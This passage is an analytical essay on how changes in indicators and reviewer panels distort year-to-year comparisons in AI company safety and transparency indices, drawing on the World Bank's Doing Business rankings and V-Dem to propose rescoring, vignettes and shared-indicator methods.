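Stanford CRFM's website, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), describes the 2025 edition as the first with different indicators. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) report in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that 55 indicators were new, 36 were adapted from old ones and only 9 stayed the same. They deliberately made some indicators stricter. For example, a company used to earn a point for almost any description of what its model could do, even one as vague as "text generation". It now has to list the capabilities it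 optimized for in the later stages of training. A company that published the same text in both years could therefore lose the point.

Wan and colleagues also name other possible causes of the lower average, including different companies and different ways of gathering the evidence. To remove one of these causes, they compared only the nine companies scored in both years, and seven of the nine had fallen. They don't give an average for the nine, but we can work it out from the changes they and Stanford CRFM report. (The ranges are there because AI21 Labs' fall appears only as less than ten points.)

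| Companies compared | Average change, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|
| All companies scored in each year | −17 |
| The nine scored in both years | −5 to −6 |
| The seven of these that wrote their own report both times | −1 to −2 |

About two thirds of the 17-point fall came from a change in which companies the index covered. The four new companies, including xAI and DeepSeek, averaged only 21.5 points. Much of the rest came from Mistral and Anthropic, which wrote their own disclosure reports in 2024 but left the researchers to write them in 2025. The average for the other seven companies hardly changed, although IBM gained 31 points and Meta lost 29. The paper's abstract nevertheless cites the fall from 58 to 40 as a sign that transparency had got worse.

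The same mistake is easy to make with FLI's scores. The average for all companies in the Index fell by 0.28 in July 2026, but the average for the eight companies graded both times fell by only 0.16. The difference comes from the addition of Mistral.

Wan and colleagues then held the indicators fixed too, by comparing what companies had disclosed under the nine unchanged ones. They found that some companies had disclosed less. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025, and AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data. But they don't give scores for the nine indicators alone, so we don't know how much of the fall came from stricter criteria.

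They also looked into why companies that wrote their own reports scored higher, a question that also applies to FLI's company survey. These companies averaged 54, and the others averaged 25. Writing a report may raise a company's score, or more open companies may be more willing to write one. Six of the indicators depend on information that is already public, such as a model's terms of use, so a report can't reveal anything new about them. On these six, companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 points, and the others averaged 3.5.

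Every company earned two of the six points, which makes that gap look small. On the other four, the averages were 2.6 and 1.5, proportionally almost as wide a gap as in the whole index. Companies that don't write reports would probably have scored much lower anyway. The evidence is thin, with only four indicators and thirteen companies, but it is a reason to doubt that xAI lost most of its points in July 2026 just because it ignored FLI's survey.

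### Rescoring earlier years

The World Bank's Doing Business ranking compared countries on how easy their regulations made it to run a company, using measures such as how long it took to get a construction permit. When the Bank changed its method, it scored the previous year's data with both the old and new methods. Since the data were the same, any difference between the two scores came from the method.

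This practice became important in January 2018, when Paul Romer, the World Bank's chief economist, told the Wall Street Journal that he would recalculate the rankings going back at least four years. He was especially worried about Chile, whose rank had dropped sharply under its left-leaning president, Michelle Bachelet. According to the report quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Doing Business Index is being recalibrated* (2018), Romer thought the political motivations of World Bank staff might have tainted Chile's rank. Within days he withdrew this suggestion and said he had seen no sign of manipulation.

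Two finance researchers then audited the data for Chile and twelve other economies. Morck and Shou (2018), in *On the Integrity of the “Ease of Doing Business” Indicators*, found no manipulation and considered every change of method reasonable. (The World Bank ended Doing Business in 2021 after an investigation into irregularities in other countries' data.) The audit includes Chile's overall scores, out of 100, by both methods:

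| Edition with a new method | Chile, old method | Chile, new method | Average country, old method | Average country, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 72.8 | 71.8 | 61.2 | 60.3 |
| 2016 | 71.9 | 70.9 | 61.1 | 60.0 |
| 2017 | 71.2 | 70.4 | 60.5 | 60.2 |

Each row shows how a new method changed the previous year's score. To see how Chile itself changed, we can compare the new score in one row with the old score in the next, because the World Bank calculated both by the same method. Chile's score rose by 0.1 points (from 71.8 to 71.9) and then by 0.3 (from 70.9 to 71.2). It fell by 2.4 points from the first figure to the last, even though it rose slightly whenever the method stayed the same.

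The average country improved by 1.3 points over the same period, so Chile did fall behind. In *Doing Business*, a post on his website, Romer recalculated the ranking using only the variables available for all five years from 2013 to 2017. Chile dropped 5 places, compared with 21 to 23 places in the published rankings.

The new methods lowered Chile's score by only about 0.4 points more than the average country's. That seems too little to cost it more than fifteen places, unless the countries with similar scores lost less than the average.

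Chile was also unusual. Sandefur and Wadhwa, in *Chart of the Week #3*, recalculated the rankings from 2006 to 2018 with a fixed method and a fixed set of countries. For most countries, the gap between the original and recalculated rankings was much smaller than for Chile. A new method can therefore make little difference on average and still badly misrepresent one country, or one AI company.

Morck and Shou called the World Bank's practice "helpful, but inadequate", because rescoring a single year leaves researchers unable to compare older scores with new ones. They suggested publishing a second set of scores based only on the parts of the index that had never changed. They also advised the World Bank to add indicators for newly important subjects and leave the existing ones unchanged. They argued that if changes of method can move a score, a government whose institutions are getting worse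 can blame the method, and one that has made real reforms can't prove it. This argument about incentives applies to FLI too.

Rescoring also requires the right data. In the World Bank's *Wrong criticisms of Doing Business*, Shanta Devarajan replied to Sandefur and Wadhwa that the data for a fixed comparison no longer existed. For instance, the World Bank stopped counting the documents that traders needed at the border when it dropped that measure. FLI is better placed because it still has its old grading sheets, although the December 2025 sheets have no sections on safety incidents or military use.

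### Measuring how strict each reviewer is

FLI relies on judgment, whereas Doing Business relied largely on facts such as fees and waiting times. FLI's problem is therefore closer to that of Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project at the University of Gothenburg. V-Dem asks thousands of experts to rate countries on questions such as how free the press is, usually with several experts for each country. Most of them rate only the country they know best, so a low rating for press freedom can result from either an unfree press or a strict expert.

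V-Dem has two ways of telling these apart. Some experts also rate a second country, so some experts on different countries have judged the same thing. It also asks experts to rate short descriptions of invented countries, known as anchoring vignettes. Everyone reads the same text, so if one expert gives an invented country a 3 and another gives it a 2, the second is probably stricter. A statistical model uses all these ratings to estimate each expert's strictness and reliability, adjusts the country scores, and gives a range of uncertainty for each.

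This works well for differences between experts, but a change in all the experts' standards over time is harder to detect. Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024) that more objective measures, such as how often incumbents lose elections, show little of the recent worldwide decline in democracy found in expert ratings. They suggested that experts may have become more pessimistic. V-Dem researchers disputed this, partly because objective measures miss much of what makes a country democratic.

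FLI would face the same difficulty if all its reviewers became stricter between two editions. Vignettes could reveal this only if the same reviewers graded them in both editions. A reviewer who gave the same description of an invented company a B- in one edition and a C in the next would have become stricter.

FLI couldn't copy V-Dem's statistical model, because two to eight reviewers per domain are too few to estimate each reviewer's strictness precisely. It could still use the vignettes about invented companies to check whether grading had become stricter. If the average grades for the invented and real companies both fell by about 0.3, FLI should not report that companies' safety practices had deteriorated.

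### Comparing only what two editions share

Designers of school tests often repeat some questions from one year to the next. If pupils do better on the new test but no better on the repeated questions, the new test was probably easier. An index can use shared indicators in the same way. The next table shows an invented example for one domain. Four of its six indicators stay the same, and all six count equally.

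| | First edition | Second edition | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average on the four shared indicators | 2.0 | 2.2 | +0.2 |
| Average on the two dropped indicators | 1.4 | – | – |
| Average on the two new indicators | – | 3.1 | – |
| Domain score | 1.8 | 2.5 | +0.7 |

The company's published grade rises from a C- to a C+. The shared indicators make up two thirds of the domain score, so the 0.2-point improvement on them accounts for only about 0.13 of the 0.7-point rise. The other 0.57 comes from replacing two indicators on which the company did badly with two on which it does well. The company may have been doing well on what the new indicators measure since long before the first edition.

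Romer used this technique, keeping only the variables available in all five years, and found a weakness in it. Between 2016 and 2017, Chile's rank moved in opposite directions under his fixed set of variables and the World Bank's, which was also the same in both years. Romer concluded that readers should look at longer trends and not make too much of one year's change. The shared items are only a sample of what an index measures, and a different sample can give a different result.

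Shared indicators also don't remove the effect of new graders. To remove it, FLI would need to compare only the grades of reviewers who served on both panels. Suppose that six reviewers grade a company in both editions, and their average falls from 2.5 to 2.4. Two others, who gave the company 3.5 on average, leave after the first edition, and a newcomer gives it 1.7. The full panel's average then falls from 2.75 to 2.3, mostly because the panel changed.

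- First edition: (6 × 2.5 + 2 × 3.5) ÷ 8 = 2.75, a B-
- Second edition: (6 × 2.4 + 1.7) ÷ 7 = 2.30, a C+

The published score falls by 0.45, although the reviewers who graded the company both times lowered its score by only 0.1. This example uses the same numbers of reviewers as FLI's last two panels.

### What FLI could publish without any new grading

FLI could start by publishing domain scores again, as it did for the first two editions, and adding the number of reviewers behind each score. It already has these numbers, and publishing them would let readers see whether xAI's grade in Current Harms could have gone any lower. Readers could also compare companies using only the domains whose indicators had stayed the same. Scores from those domains would be close to the separate set of stable scores that Morck and Shou proposed.

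FLI could already compare the grades given by reviewers who served in both the December 2025 and July 2026 editions. For each domain, it should include only the people who graded that domain both times. This would be the most direct test of whether a change of graders caused the swing in Risk Assessment.

Confidentiality is an obstacle because only one person joined the panel in July 2026. In the example above, anyone who knew the panel's average, the number of reviewers and the returning reviewers' average could work out the newcomer's grade (7 × 2.3 − 6 × 2.4 = 1.7). FLI could avoid this by publishing the change in the returning reviewers' average (−0.1) but not the two averages behind it. Publishing one change per domain, averaged over all the companies, would be safer still. That would show whether the returning reviewers had become stricter overall, but not whether they had become stricter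 with OpenAI in particular.

Domain scores can reveal individual grades too. A score of 0 means every reviewer gave an F, and if only two reviewers graded a domain, each can work out the other's grade from the average. But FLI accepted this risk in the first two editions, and outsiders still wouldn't know who had graded which domain. Having at least four reviewers in every domain, as FLI did in December 2024, would reduce the risk.

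### What would take more of the reviewers' time

Regrading old sheets would show most clearly whether a grade changed because of the evidence or the graders. FLI could ask the next panel to grade the December 2025 and July 2026 Risk Assessment sheets for four companies, such as OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Z.ai. If the panel gave OpenAI a B for the first sheet and a C+ for the second, that would mean the evidence about its testing had become weaker. If it gave both sheets the same grade, that would mean the original drop came from the graders.

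This would require eight more grades from each reviewer. A reviewer who grades all nine companies in all six domains already gives 54, so the work would increase by about 15%. The percentage would be higher for someone who grades only one or two domains. FLI gave reviewers about ten days for the December 2025 edition, so it would need to allow more time or pay for the extra work.

Reviewers' prior knowledge could also bias the regrading. Many of them remember the published grades, and a sheet that mentions GPT-5 is obviously about OpenAI in 2025. FLI could remove company and model names, but the details of the tests would often identify them. Testing methods have also changed since 2025, and a reviewer may judge an old sheet by what companies do now. Still, regrading would have the same people grade both sheets at the same time, which FLI has never done.

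Vignettes would take less time. Two half-page descriptions for each domain would be enough to notice a large change in standards. One might describe a company that tests for biological and cyber risks before release, pays its outside evaluators and doesn't say who can stop a launch. Because the company is invented, reviewers would have no published grade to remember, though they may remember their own. FLI could report only the change in the average, without publishing anyone's answers. But half a page is much easier to grade than a real sheet with dozens of documents behind it, so a reviewer who grades vignettes consistently may still grade real sheets inconsistently.

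FLI could also ask reviewers for two grades whenever it changes a domain's indicators, one with the new indicators and one without. In July 2026 this would have meant one extra grade per company in Current Harms, and it would have shown directly how the indicators on incidents and military use changed each score. Reviewers may find it hard to ignore the new indicators once they have read them, so they should give the grade without them first.

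### When fixed indicators go stale

FLI can still have good reason to change its indicators, because with a fixed list, companies would eventually get good grades for solving old problems. Wan and colleagues replaced most of their indicators because the 2023 list had nothing on subjects that had since become important, such as data generated by AI models and the protocols that AI agents use. FLI would have had the same problem if it had left safety incidents out of Current Harms in 2026.

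Narrow indicators go out of date sooner than broad ones. Wan and colleagues define theirs so precisely that two people scoring the same company independently agreed 89.4% of the time, but precise criteria need frequent updating. FLI's indicators are mostly broad subjects such as external safety testing, which will stay relevant for years. But reviewers' idea of good testing will change as models improve. The grading standard can therefore shift even in domains where the list of indicators hasn't changed, so FLI needs vignettes or regrading there too.

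A reasonable compromise would be to keep a core of indicators in each domain unchanged for a set period, perhaps four editions, and let the others change freely. FLI would then publish two scores for each domain, one for the core indicators and a full score for all of them. Reviewers would have to give twice as many grades but would have little extra to read, because they already have the evidence. Companies would know in advance which practices FLI would keep tracking. This may tempt some to neglect the rest, but doing so would still lower their full score.
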